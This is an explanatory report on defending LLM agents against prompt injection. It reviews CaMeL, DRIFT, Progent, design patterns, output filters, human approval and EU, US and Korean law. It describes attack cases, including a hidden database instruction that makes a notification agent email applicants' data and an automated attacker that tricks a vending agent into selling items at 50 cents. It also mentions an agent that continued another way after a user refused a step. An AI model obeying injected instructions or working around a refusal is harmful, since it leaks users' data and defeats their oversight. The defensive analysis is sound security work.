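An ordinary assistant chooses its actions after reading $d\,\Vert\,u\,\Vert\,r$, the developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved text. In CaMeL, the plan is

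$$\text{program}=P(d\,\Vert\,u)$$

This formula does not include the retrieved text $r$. An attacker who controls $r$ can influence which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a step to the program.

On AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, an agent using OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% under attack with CaMeL and 84% without it. With CaMeL, there were no successful attacks of the kind it is meant to stop. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and adds that CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens.

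The guarantee doesn't cover whether the information the agent passes on is true. Acme's email could get the quarantined model to return a false date, and the program would send it to Julia. The CaMeL paper explicitly leaves misleading summaries out of scope. It also shows that information can leak indirectly. If a program opens an outside web page only when a private file contains a certain word, the page's owner can learn from a visit that the file contains that word. The labels can also be wrong from the start, for example if the accountant pastes text from a malicious web page into her own request.

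### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

CaMeL scores well on AgentDojo partly because few of the benchmark's tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing something new. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of the 97 do. It introduces 60 tasks that all require such a change, such as a purchase where the agent finds an instruction on the website to log in first. CaMeL completed none of them with any of four models, while GPT-4o without a defence completed 53%.

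No attack on CaMeL succeeded either, but that means little because the agent completed none of the tasks. That failure is expected, since every task needed a step that the agent could learn about only from outside text. People's real requests are probably a mix of tasks that need such a step and tasks that don't, so how much usefulness CaMeL sacrifices depends on who is using it.

Some designs, such as DRIFT, allow the plan to change. DRIFT starts with a plan and has a language model check any departure from it. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that the system completed 17.8% of AgentDojo's six open-ended tasks, compared with 25.7% for an undefended agent and none for CaMeL. On Li and colleagues' tasks with GPT-4o, DRIFT completed 30% and reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 0.8%.

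Those attacks were fixed, but *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an adaptive attacker. The adaptive attacks more than doubled DRIFT's failure rate on each of three models, to between 1.5% and 9.0%. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of five models.

Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permitted tools and arguments, was a less disruptive compromise. It lowered the task completion rate by at most 7 percentage points, and attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% without a defence. But on Li and colleagues' longer tasks, Progent reduced GPT-4o's completion rate from 53% to 7% because its rules gradually blocked tools that the agent still needed.

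Progent updates its rules using a language model, which attackers can target. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack that disguised the malicious action as a routine step so that this model would permit it. It worked 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for an ordinary attack, perhaps because the milder wording was also less likely to influence the agent. They tried only one such attack on one small model, and their company builds security tools of this type.

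Users can reduce the risk by making specific requests. Ma and colleagues found that a standard attack on undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the request let outside text determine the action, such as "do all the tasks on my to-do list" at a given web address. For more precise requests, the rates were 43% and 64%. The accountant's instruction to "deal with anything simple" is risky because it also lets outside text determine the action.

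### CaMeL with several agents

Companies increasingly have one agent assign work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether this is safe when every agent uses CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send Julia a Slack message summarizing some job applicants. The coordinating agent got the data from a database agent and passed the summary to a notification agent. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider.

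The first two agents correctly treated the instruction as data. But the coordinating agent then included the summary in its written request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planning model read the hidden instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to the outsider.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels on the data. On the benchmark used to test it, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. An attacker who knows about the gap in the separate-agent setup can target it, so the gap is more serious than the 0.2% suggests.

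### One mail assistant, eight designs

CaMeL is one of several designs that restrict in advance what an agent can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read outside text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of these three properties within one session: it reads untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should supervise it.

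The table applies these designs to the accountant's assistant. In one attack, a stranger uses an email to try to make the assistant send out her invoices. In the other, the stranger uses the email to try to put false bank details into a summary or a reply.

| Design | Theft of invoices | False bank details | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | Possible | Possible | None |
| Fixed menu: the model turns her request into a preset command and never reads the mail | Stopped | The model can't add any | Summaries and drafts |
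| Plan first: the model lists its tool calls before it opens the mail | Stopped if the plan sends no email; otherwise the attacker may alter the recipient or text | Possible | Tasks whose steps depend on an email |
| One model per email, which may answer only yes or no | Stopped, though a hostile email can get itself misfiled | Stopped | Summaries and drafts |
| Two models, as in CaMeL | Stopped, if rules also control where private data may go | Possible | "Deal with anything simple" |
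| Rule of two: reads only trusted senders | Stopped, unless someone steals a trusted account | Same | Mail from new customers |
| Rule of two: no private data | Nothing to steal | Possible | Most of what a mail assistant is for |
| Rule of two: emails only trusted people, or asks first | Stopped, unless she approves it | Possible | Unattended replies to outsiders |

The remaining pattern from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer. It is more useful for a shop's chatbot, whose customers may try to talk it into a discount, than for a mail assistant, whose user has no reason to attack it.

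Most designs that let the assistant write summaries still leave it vulnerable to false bank details, so the accountant should confirm those details by phone before paying anyone. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a mail assistant would lose little usefulness by planning its steps before reading untrusted email, because those steps should rarely depend on the email's contents. Li and colleagues' results suggest the loss could be very large. The two groups have different tasks in mind: an assistant can plan in advance how to tell colleagues about a holiday, but not how to follow a supplier's instructions for a new payment website.

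Applying the rule of two also requires developers to identify every way data can leave the system. EchoLeak needed no tool for sending email, because it put the data in the address of an image that the browser then loaded. Meta itself warns that an agent can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### Filtering the output

Ordinary software can also check a model's output before anyone receives it. Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), using a chatbot with three secret codes in its standing instructions. An attacking model sent the chatbot ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, building on whatever had worked. The researchers tried nine configurations, with more than 20,000 attacks in total.

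Five configurations that relied on a single defence, such as warnings, markers or screening of the user's messages, each leaked most or all of the codes within 300 rounds. Only the two with an output filter, which blocked any response that repeated part of the instructions word for word, never leaked. The researchers ran both three more times, with 5,000 attacks per run, and again recorded no leaks.

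This task was very narrow because the developers knew in advance exactly which text to protect. The researchers also counted only exact matches as leaks, so the filter blocked almost everything they would have counted. A response that spelled out a code letter by letter could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses reworded and encoded leaks.

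Their scores also suggest that something besides the filter protected the codes. When they combined all the other defences without it, 23 of 5,000 attacks produced a leak, but no leak scored high enough to contain a code. They revealed only the chatbot's name or parts of its instructions. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

An output filter is still a sensible protection for passwords, which software can recognise exactly, although Deep and colleagues advise keeping them out of prompts altogether. It would do less for the accountant, because an invoice can safely go to the client who owes the money but not to a stranger. The software therefore has to check the recipient as well as the text.

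### Human approval and logs

Many of these designs ask the user to approve risky actions, which helps only if users read the requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

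An automated check, itself a model, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the check the default. The testers had none of their own files at stake, so developers on real projects may be more careful. People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where those who relied on approval requests let through 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. Among the first 94 participants, those who wrote their own permission rules blocked 25 percentage points less of this overreach.

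The approval requests are often at fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave them too little information. For example, a request to run a script may show the script's name but not what it will do.

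Protection also depends on exactly what the user approves. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves a reply, but the software records only that the agent may send one email. An injected instruction then uses that one email to send out private data, so the reply isn't sent. Approving the exact recipient and text prevents this. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even then, an attacker could hide data in characters that don't show on the screen.

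People may pay more attention if they are asked to approve fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests, though they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Refusing a single step can also achieve little. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent continued in a different way.

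An automated check that replaces the person is itself a model that attackers can fool. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injections worked on its newest models with the check turned on. But the average success rate without the check was only 0.09%, or less than one attack in 720, so the test can't show how much the check added. In a separate test, the check missed 7% of attacks designed to defeat it, even after improvements.

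Logs help with attacks that get past the other defences. David C recommends recording tool calls and, where possible, everything the model reads and writes. Attackers usually need several tries, so a series of failed calls can be an early warning. An attacker who has practised on a private copy won't produce those failures, but logs can still show afterwards which users received a malicious email and what their assistants did.

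### Cross-checking sensors

Nobody can approve every sensor reading in a moving car, so the car has to detect false ones automatically. It can compare readings from sensors that work in different ways, such as lidar and radar.

How much this helps depends on what the car does when its sensors disagree. Suppose it has three sensors, and an attacker can fool each with probability $q=0.1$, independently of the others. If the car brakes whenever any sensor detects an obstacle, the attacker must fool all three to hide an obstacle but only one to plant one, as with repeated chances to see a road sign. Hiding an obstacle then works 0.1% of the time and planting one works 27% of the time. If the car brakes only when at least two sensors agree, both probabilities are $3q^2(1-q)+q^3$, or 2.8%. With one sensor, both would be 10%. The first rule protects pedestrians best, but it makes it easy to force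 a car to brake suddenly on a motorway, which is also dangerous.

The sensors may not fail independently, since an attacker can target two at once or wait until one is unreliable, as in the GPS attack on Apollo. Comparing GPS directly with lidar during that attack would have shown that one of them was wrong, although not which, and the car could then have slowed down. Inertial sensors are a useful third source, but their errors build up over time.

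Cross-checking has had a harder test in software. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that control a computer by looking at its screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so it writes a plan with an average of about 40 branches per task to cover what might appear. These agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. But an attacker could still steer an agent into the wrong branch. In one example, the agent's plan was to deal with cookie notices, so it clicked an advertisement that looked like one.

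Foerster and colleagues tried two cross-checks and designed an attack on each. The first compared what the agent saw with the web page's underlying code, but a fake notice can appear in both. The second used another model to check the agent's choice. The researchers altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the first model gave a location and an explanation that would look right to the second model. In these tests, the attacker supplied the advertisement's image and its code, so both checks relied partly on the attacker's material. Fooling a car's camera and radar together is harder, because the attacker needs different equipment for each.

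## What do laws and standards require now?

Engineers can limit what a hijacked assistant can do, but no law lists the limits to build in. The European Union has some of the most detailed binding rules on attacks against AI, but the main provision won't apply until December 2027 and won't cover most AI products, including ordinary mail assistants. Laws on software security, vehicles, personal data and defective products fill some of the gaps.

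### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sorts systems by risk. Article 15 applies to those it classes as high-risk, which must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. The text in the European Commission's *Article 15* starts with a general duty to make systems resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. It then lists problems that the provider's technical measures must address "where appropriate":

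| Term in Article 15 | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulation of the training data | The 250 documents that planted a backdoor |
| Model poisoning | Manipulation of ready-made components used in training | A purchased model with a hidden trigger |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs designed to make the model err | Hidden keywords in a CV |
| Confidentiality attacks | Not defined further | Working out whether a patient's record was in the training data |
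| Model flaws | Not defined further | |

Prompt injection isn't on the list, but it fits both the general duty and the description of inputs designed to cause a mistake, so a provider can't safely ignore it. It is less clear whether jailbreaks are covered, because the attacker is the system's own user and may not count as an "unauthorised third party".

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires cybersecurity measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". This sensibly allows the maker of a CV screener to do less than the maker of a system that controls a power grid. But the article sets no maximum attack success rate, so a provider cannot tell from it whether a model that obeys one prompt injection in 500 is secure enough. Providers must publish their accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires them to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity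 they have tested for, but they can choose the metric.

The EU AI Act's vocabulary adds to the difficulty, because researchers often use "robustness" for resistance to attack, while the Act's paragraph on robustness is about errors and faults. The Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but doesn't explicitly extend this duty to cybersecurity. Nolte et al. (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to match the legal terms to the ones researchers use.

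### Which systems, and from when

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is a safety component of a regulated product. The listed uses include screening job applicants and scoring people's credit, but exclude biometric systems that only verify that people are who they claim to be. Article 15 will therefore cover a CV-screening program that white text can fool, but generally not a bank's face check like the one that let a man open 47 accounts.

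The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, postponed these rules. They had been due to apply to listed uses from August 2026, but will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. Standards were late, as were the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

Many systems will be exempt from the new requirements for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This could discourage some providers from improving security, because a major redesign would make the product subject to all the requirements.

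### A standard still in draft

Providers may choose how to meet Article 15, but the easiest way will be to follow a harmonised standard. Once the EU has listed such a standard in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a system that meets the standard complies. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

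The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, went out for comment in May 2026, with a closing date of 15 July according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the usual final vote if the response at this stage was positive. They would then deal with the comments in the next version, so the first could be published with faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

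In their draft *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC accept that nobody can fully eliminate the security risks specific to AI. Under the draft, a provider that can't reasonably use a recommended technique may use another if it justifies the choice in its documentation.

The draft is clearer than Article 15 in some places. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, and its definition of data poisoning includes material a system retrieves while in use, such as the BBC journalist's hot-dog page. It sets out separate measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each attack listed in Article 15, but gives generative AI only one short clause. It also requires adversarial testing and criteria that a system must meet to pass. Much will depend on how strict those criteria are and whether the tests must include adaptive attacks.

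### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers far more AI products because it applies whether or not they are high-risk. It covers hardware and software on the EU market that connects to a device or network, including apps and any of the maker's servers that an app needs to do its job. A cloud service that isn't part of such a product falls under the NIS2 directive instead, if its provider is at least medium-sized.

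Most of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, design their products accordingly, and deal with vulnerabilities for a support period of normally at least five years. For high-risk AI, the assessment must consider poisoning and adversarial attacks. A high-risk AI product will also satisfy the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and its manufacturer declares that it reaches the level of protection Article 15 demands. It must still meet the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness.

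The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", according to Danish Standards' *Cyber Resilience Act and the horizontal standards* (2025). The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems to include an assistant's susceptibility to prompt injection. Regulators are unlikely to ban every mail assistant, as a literal reading could require, because the requirement depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment and applies only "where applicable". If a requirement doesn't suit a product, the manufacturer must explain why and reduce the risk in another way, for instance by limiting the product to trusted environments or warning users. This exception wouldn't excuse an ordinary bug with a known fix, such as the missing check on clicks in Claude for Chrome.

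The reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, within 24 hours. It must send more detail within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. It must also inform affected users. The duty to report arises when a malicious actor exploits the vulnerability, so a flaw like EchoLeak, which has no known victims, wouldn't require such a report.

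Detailed standards are only beginning to appear for this Act too. The first came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

### Vehicles

The EU regulates vehicle safety separately, so cars fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, and Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't apply to them directly. The EU plans to add requirements like those in Article 15 to its vehicle rules. For now, the main security rule for cars is UN Regulation 155, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024. Japan also applies it, but the United States doesn't.

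Under Regulation 155, a carmaker needs a certificate showing that it manages cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life, and then approval for each type of vehicle. An annex lists threats the carmaker must consider, including fake satellite-navigation messages and interference with sensors. The annex's remedy for fake messages is to check that incoming messages are authentic. Ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no authentication data for a car to check, although Europe's Galileo satellites began offering an authentication service in 2025.

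Altered road signs aren't on the list, but carmakers must also assess any other relevant risk. A carmaker could reasonably rate attacks that hide stop signs as low risk, since altered signs rarely fooled the production cars that researchers tested. Laser attacks that hide pedestrians would be harder to dismiss.

### Compensation when a third party attacks

EU member states must put the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It treats software as a product. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

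Under Article 13 of the directive, a manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim when a defect in its product and a third party's act together cause the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. Suppose an attacker uses lasers to hide a pedestrian from a self-driving car, and the car hits the pedestrian. If the car was defective, its manufacturer must compensate the pedestrian in full, though it may try to recover some of the money from the attacker.

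A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a successful attack doesn't in itself prove that the car was defective. When every car on sale has the same weakness, a manufacturer can argue that nobody was entitled to expect better. The victim's case is much stronger if the manufacturer broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, because the court must then presume a defect unless the manufacturer disproves it. The security laws can therefore help victims even when no regulator takes action.

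Manufacturers also have a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. It would be difficult to use for prompt injection or lidar spoofing, since researchers have been publishing such attacks for years.

### Voluntary standards and guidance

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, published baseline security requirements for AI in April 2025 as TS 104 223. Its successor, EN 304 223, became a full European standard the following winter. Both grew out of a British government code of practice and have 13 principles, covering an AI system from design to disposal. Under one provision, developers and operators should give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and assess the risk of each. This is much closer than Article 15 to the designs that limit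 what a fooled agent can do. ETSI's standard covers AI systems of every risk level, but it is voluntary, and a system that follows it isn't presumed to meet the AI Act.

NIST has been adapting its existing security frameworks to AI. In December 2025 it published a draft profile that covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. It is also selecting security controls for particular uses, including single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on agent security, including indirect prompt injection, and in February it launched an initiative on standards for agents.

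National cyber agencies have also issued joint guidance, none of it binding. British and American agencies published guidelines on secure AI development in November 2023, with partners from 16 other countries. In May 2025, agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand recommended digital signatures and records of where data came from, which make poisoning harder. A customer can write this guidance into a contract, and a court may use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

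### The United States and South Korea

The United States has no federal law that sets general security requirements for AI systems. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and has often used that power against companies with poor data security. Every state requires that people be notified of data breaches, but these laws usually cover only listed kinds of information, such as Social Security or bank account numbers, so a leaked private letter might not count. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it focuses on catastrophic risks.

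Federal guidance on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary, but regulators can order recalls for safety defects. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet.

Several proposals are before Congress. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would make AI developers liable for defective design and failure to warn. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three broader proposals, none of which has become law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This could matter a great deal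 for hijacked agents, depending on how the final wording treats actions that an attacker intended but the developer didn't. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026, well before the EU's high-risk rules. It requires operators of "high-impact" AI, including systems used for hiring and loan decisions, to manage risks, protect users and provide human oversight. The government promised at least a year without fines, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. A mail assistant wouldn't normally be high-impact, but if it leaked personal data, Korea's separate privacy law would require the company responsible to tell the people affected within 72 hours.

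### A hijacked mail assistant

Suppose the accountant also uses an AI app to manage her private email at home in the EU. A stranger's message gets the app to send out her tax return and a scan of her passport. The app's maker runs it on its own servers, using a language model rented from a larger developer.

| Law | What it requires if the leak happens now | What changes by 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Nothing, because a mail assistant isn't high-risk | Nothing |
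| Cyber Resilience Act | The app's maker must report the attack and inform affected users | For versions sold from December 2027, it must also have assessed the risk and designed the app securely |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The company responsible for the data must have had suitable security, and must usually report the breach within 72 hours | No change scheduled in the AI Act amendment |
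| Product Liability Directive | Nothing, because it doesn't yet apply | Compensation for some kinds of damage, but not for a privacy leak alone |
| UN Regulation 155 | Nothing, because it covers only vehicles | Nothing |

Data protection law helps her most. It applies whatever risk class the AI Act assigns to the system, as the European Union confirmed in the amendment. If the risk to her is high, the company must tell her about the breach directly. She can also claim compensation for distress. In a 2023 case about hackers who broke into Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an organisation must prove its security was suitable, although a breach alone doesn't prove it was inadequate. The organisation also can't escape liability merely because criminals caused the damage. An app maker would therefore have to justify letting an assistant that reads strangers' messages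 send attachments to anyone.

The liability directive would do less for her, even with a version of the app released after 9 December. It covers injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work. It doesn't cover a copied passport or money that a thief later takes from her account. If the same email had made the app delete her family photographs, she could claim the cost of restoring them. The strict rule about third-party attackers therefore doesn't protect against the theft of information, one of the main harms from prompt injection.

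If the rented model is among the most capable, a different part of the AI Act requires its developer to test it against attacks, reduce risks that could affect the EU as a whole, and protect it from theft and tampering. One person's leaked tax return is very unlikely to count as a risk on that scale. The accountant has no duties under data protection law, because she was using the app for purely personal purposes.

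Her position would change if a small employer used the same app to rank job applicants. That is a high-risk use, and from December 2027 the employer would probably count as the system's provider, responsible for meeting Article 15. Under the amended Act, the app's maker would have to supply documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that the app must not be turned into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer responsible for the security of a model that it cannot inspect or retrain.

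## What should governance principles require?

The EU's main rule on AI security doesn't cover the accountant's mail assistant. Governance principles are usually broader than laws but voluntary. They set out what anyone who builds or uses AI should do, and legislators often borrow from them.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, wrote the first set of AI principles that governments agreed on. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), last revised in 2024, isn't legally binding, but governments that adopt it make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. By the time of that revision, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*.

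Under the OECD's principle 1.4, an AI system should function appropriately and pose no "unreasonable" safety or security risks in normal use, foreseeable misuse "or other adverse conditions". A jailbreak is a foreseeable misuse, while a stranger's malicious email fits better under adverse conditions. These include digital security risks, according to the commentary in *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*. Where appropriate, people should also be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. Principle 1.5 also calls for record-keeping and continuous risk management, with duties that depend on each party's role and "ability to act".

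The *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a civil society document from The Public Voice, is shorter and stricter. Its cybersecurity obligation is a single sentence: "Institutions must secure AI systems against cybersecurity threats." The Public Voice explains in the explanatory memorandum that "even well-designed systems may be the target of hostile actors". The evidence now supports the stronger claim that attackers often succeed in fooling well-designed systems.

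Suppose the maker of a mail assistant finds that one hostile email in 500 still works. Under the OECD principles, the maker would have to decide whether that risk is unreasonable, record its reasons, keep logs and have a way to shut the assistant down. It could then release the product. A literal reading of the Universal Guidelines would forbid the release, because nobody knows how to secure such an assistant completely. One passage in the memorandum is less strict and says developers should take the risk of attack "into account", but another says a project with substantial cybersecurity risks should not go ahead. Neither document specifies how to test the assistant or what to publish about it.

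Principles this general are hard to enforce. The OECD leaves the meaning of "unreasonable" largely to governments and existing laws, such as consumer protection law. A principle that has to cover both hiring software and cars will inevitably be somewhat vague, but others can fill in the detail. *AI Robustness, Security and Safety* (Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco, 2024) compares how governments have turned principle 1.4 into rules. UKAuthority reports that ETSI divided the 13 principles in its AI security standard into 72 that an organisation can track. The six requirements below are also more specific, and an outsider could check a developer's compliance with most of them.

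### Limit authority on the assumption that someone will fool the model

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants developers to treat prompt injection as a permanent risk and restrict what the model can do. OpenAI now takes a similar position in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), which compares an AI agent to an employee who gives refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the employee, so its software limits the size of a refund. OpenAI recommends placing the same controls on an agent as on a person doing the same job.

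If an agent faces $n$ attacks, each with a chance $p$ of success and a maximum loss $L$, the expected loss is at most

$$n\,p\,L$$

Developers mostly work on reducing $p$, the probability that an attack succeeds, but limiting a system's authority reduces $L$, the loss from a successful attack. Suppose a shop's agent receives 1,000 fraudulent refund requests a year and 0.2% succeed. The shop would lose up to $100 a year on average if refunds were limited to $50 each, and up to $40,000 if the limit were $20,000. The shop should also limit total refunds per day, because a fraudster who finds a trick that works will use it again.

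An OpenAI test shows how much the exact limit matters. The company used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. Fifty cents was the lowest price the system allowed. A minimum price equal to each item's cost would have prevented the loss on both sales, even if the agent had been just as easy to fool.

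Strict limits make agents less useful, and models are improving quickly. Under the rule that David C passes on, an agent that reads a stranger's text keeps only the stranger's privileges. The rule's author acknowledged that this would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which people tried 6,000 times by email to get a secret out of an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, and failed every time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's newest model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in an automated test, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

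These results justify loosening the limits, but not removing them. Even if all 6,000 attempts had been independent and equally good, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.05%. The agent also had explicit instructions not to reveal that kind of secret. Astra's failure rate of 0.21% is about one-eighteenth of Sol's, so a company facing the same attacks could give Astra more authority without increasing its expected loss. Governance principles should require an agent's authority to match its measured risk, so that limits can loosen as agents become safer.

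Even if AI models were no more gullible than people, there would be reason to limit their authority, since businesses already limit how much money an employee can pay out without approval. Some people object that it's unfair to demand more of machines because humans are fooled too. OpenAI has compared prompt injection to online scams, which nobody has fully solved either. The Decoder calls the comparison misleading because scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, while prompt injection exploits the way language models are built. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* argues that current models are far more gullible than people, who tend to stop and think when something feels wrong. It supports this with examples rather than a measured comparison, and it also describes how a caller posing as a police officer persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search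 their staff.

### Test with adaptive attackers and a stated budget

Developers have recently had to retire some of their own tests. OpenAI dropped two prompt injection test sets because recent models passed nearly all of the tests. Anthropic retired a browser test after every attack in it failed against three of its newer models, even without extra safeguards. The replacement test uses stronger attacks from professional testers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that, without those safeguards, 3.8% of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded. Anthropic could therefore have advertised an attack success rate of 0% or 3.8% for the same model, depending on which attacks it used.

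An attack budget specifies how many attempts the attacker gets, and ideally how much computing power and knowledge of the system. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a computer's screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, but the chance of a breach rose to 78.6% over 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. For some of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI now shows how the results change with the number of attempts, and counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt.

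Small firms can't afford to build an attacker like GPT-Red, but they don't need to, because the model's developer can do the most expensive testing. They still have to test their own combination of instructions, tools and permissions, because they can't rely on the developer's best result alone. For example, Anthropic's published rate of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser applies to Anthropic's own products with all their safeguards. Companies that build directly on the model don't get those safeguards (VentureBeat, 2026).

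Some of this testing is cheap. The 6,000-email challenge used about $500 of computing, and Dziemian and colleagues have published the software for the Gray Swan competition so that anyone can try attacks on a model. Large developers can also lend their attackers to smaller companies, much as OpenAI did with the vending machine agent from Andon Labs. A firm that can't afford to test an agent with access to customers' money can give the agent less access and test that version.

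### Publish success rates by surface and number of attempts

A surface is a setting in which an agent works, such as a browser or a coding environment. VentureBeat's comparison of what four developers had disclosed by spring 2026 found no two alike:

| Developer and model | Surfaces tested | Attacks | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Four, including coding and browsing | Adaptive, with different numbers of attempts | In the browser, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them |
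| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | One, connections to other apps | Already known | A robustness score of 0.963 out of 1 |
| Google, Gemini 3 | None published | None published | A statement that resistance had improved |
| Meta, separate protective software | One, AgentDojo's simulated office tasks | A public benchmark | Successful attacks fell from 17.6% to 1.75% |

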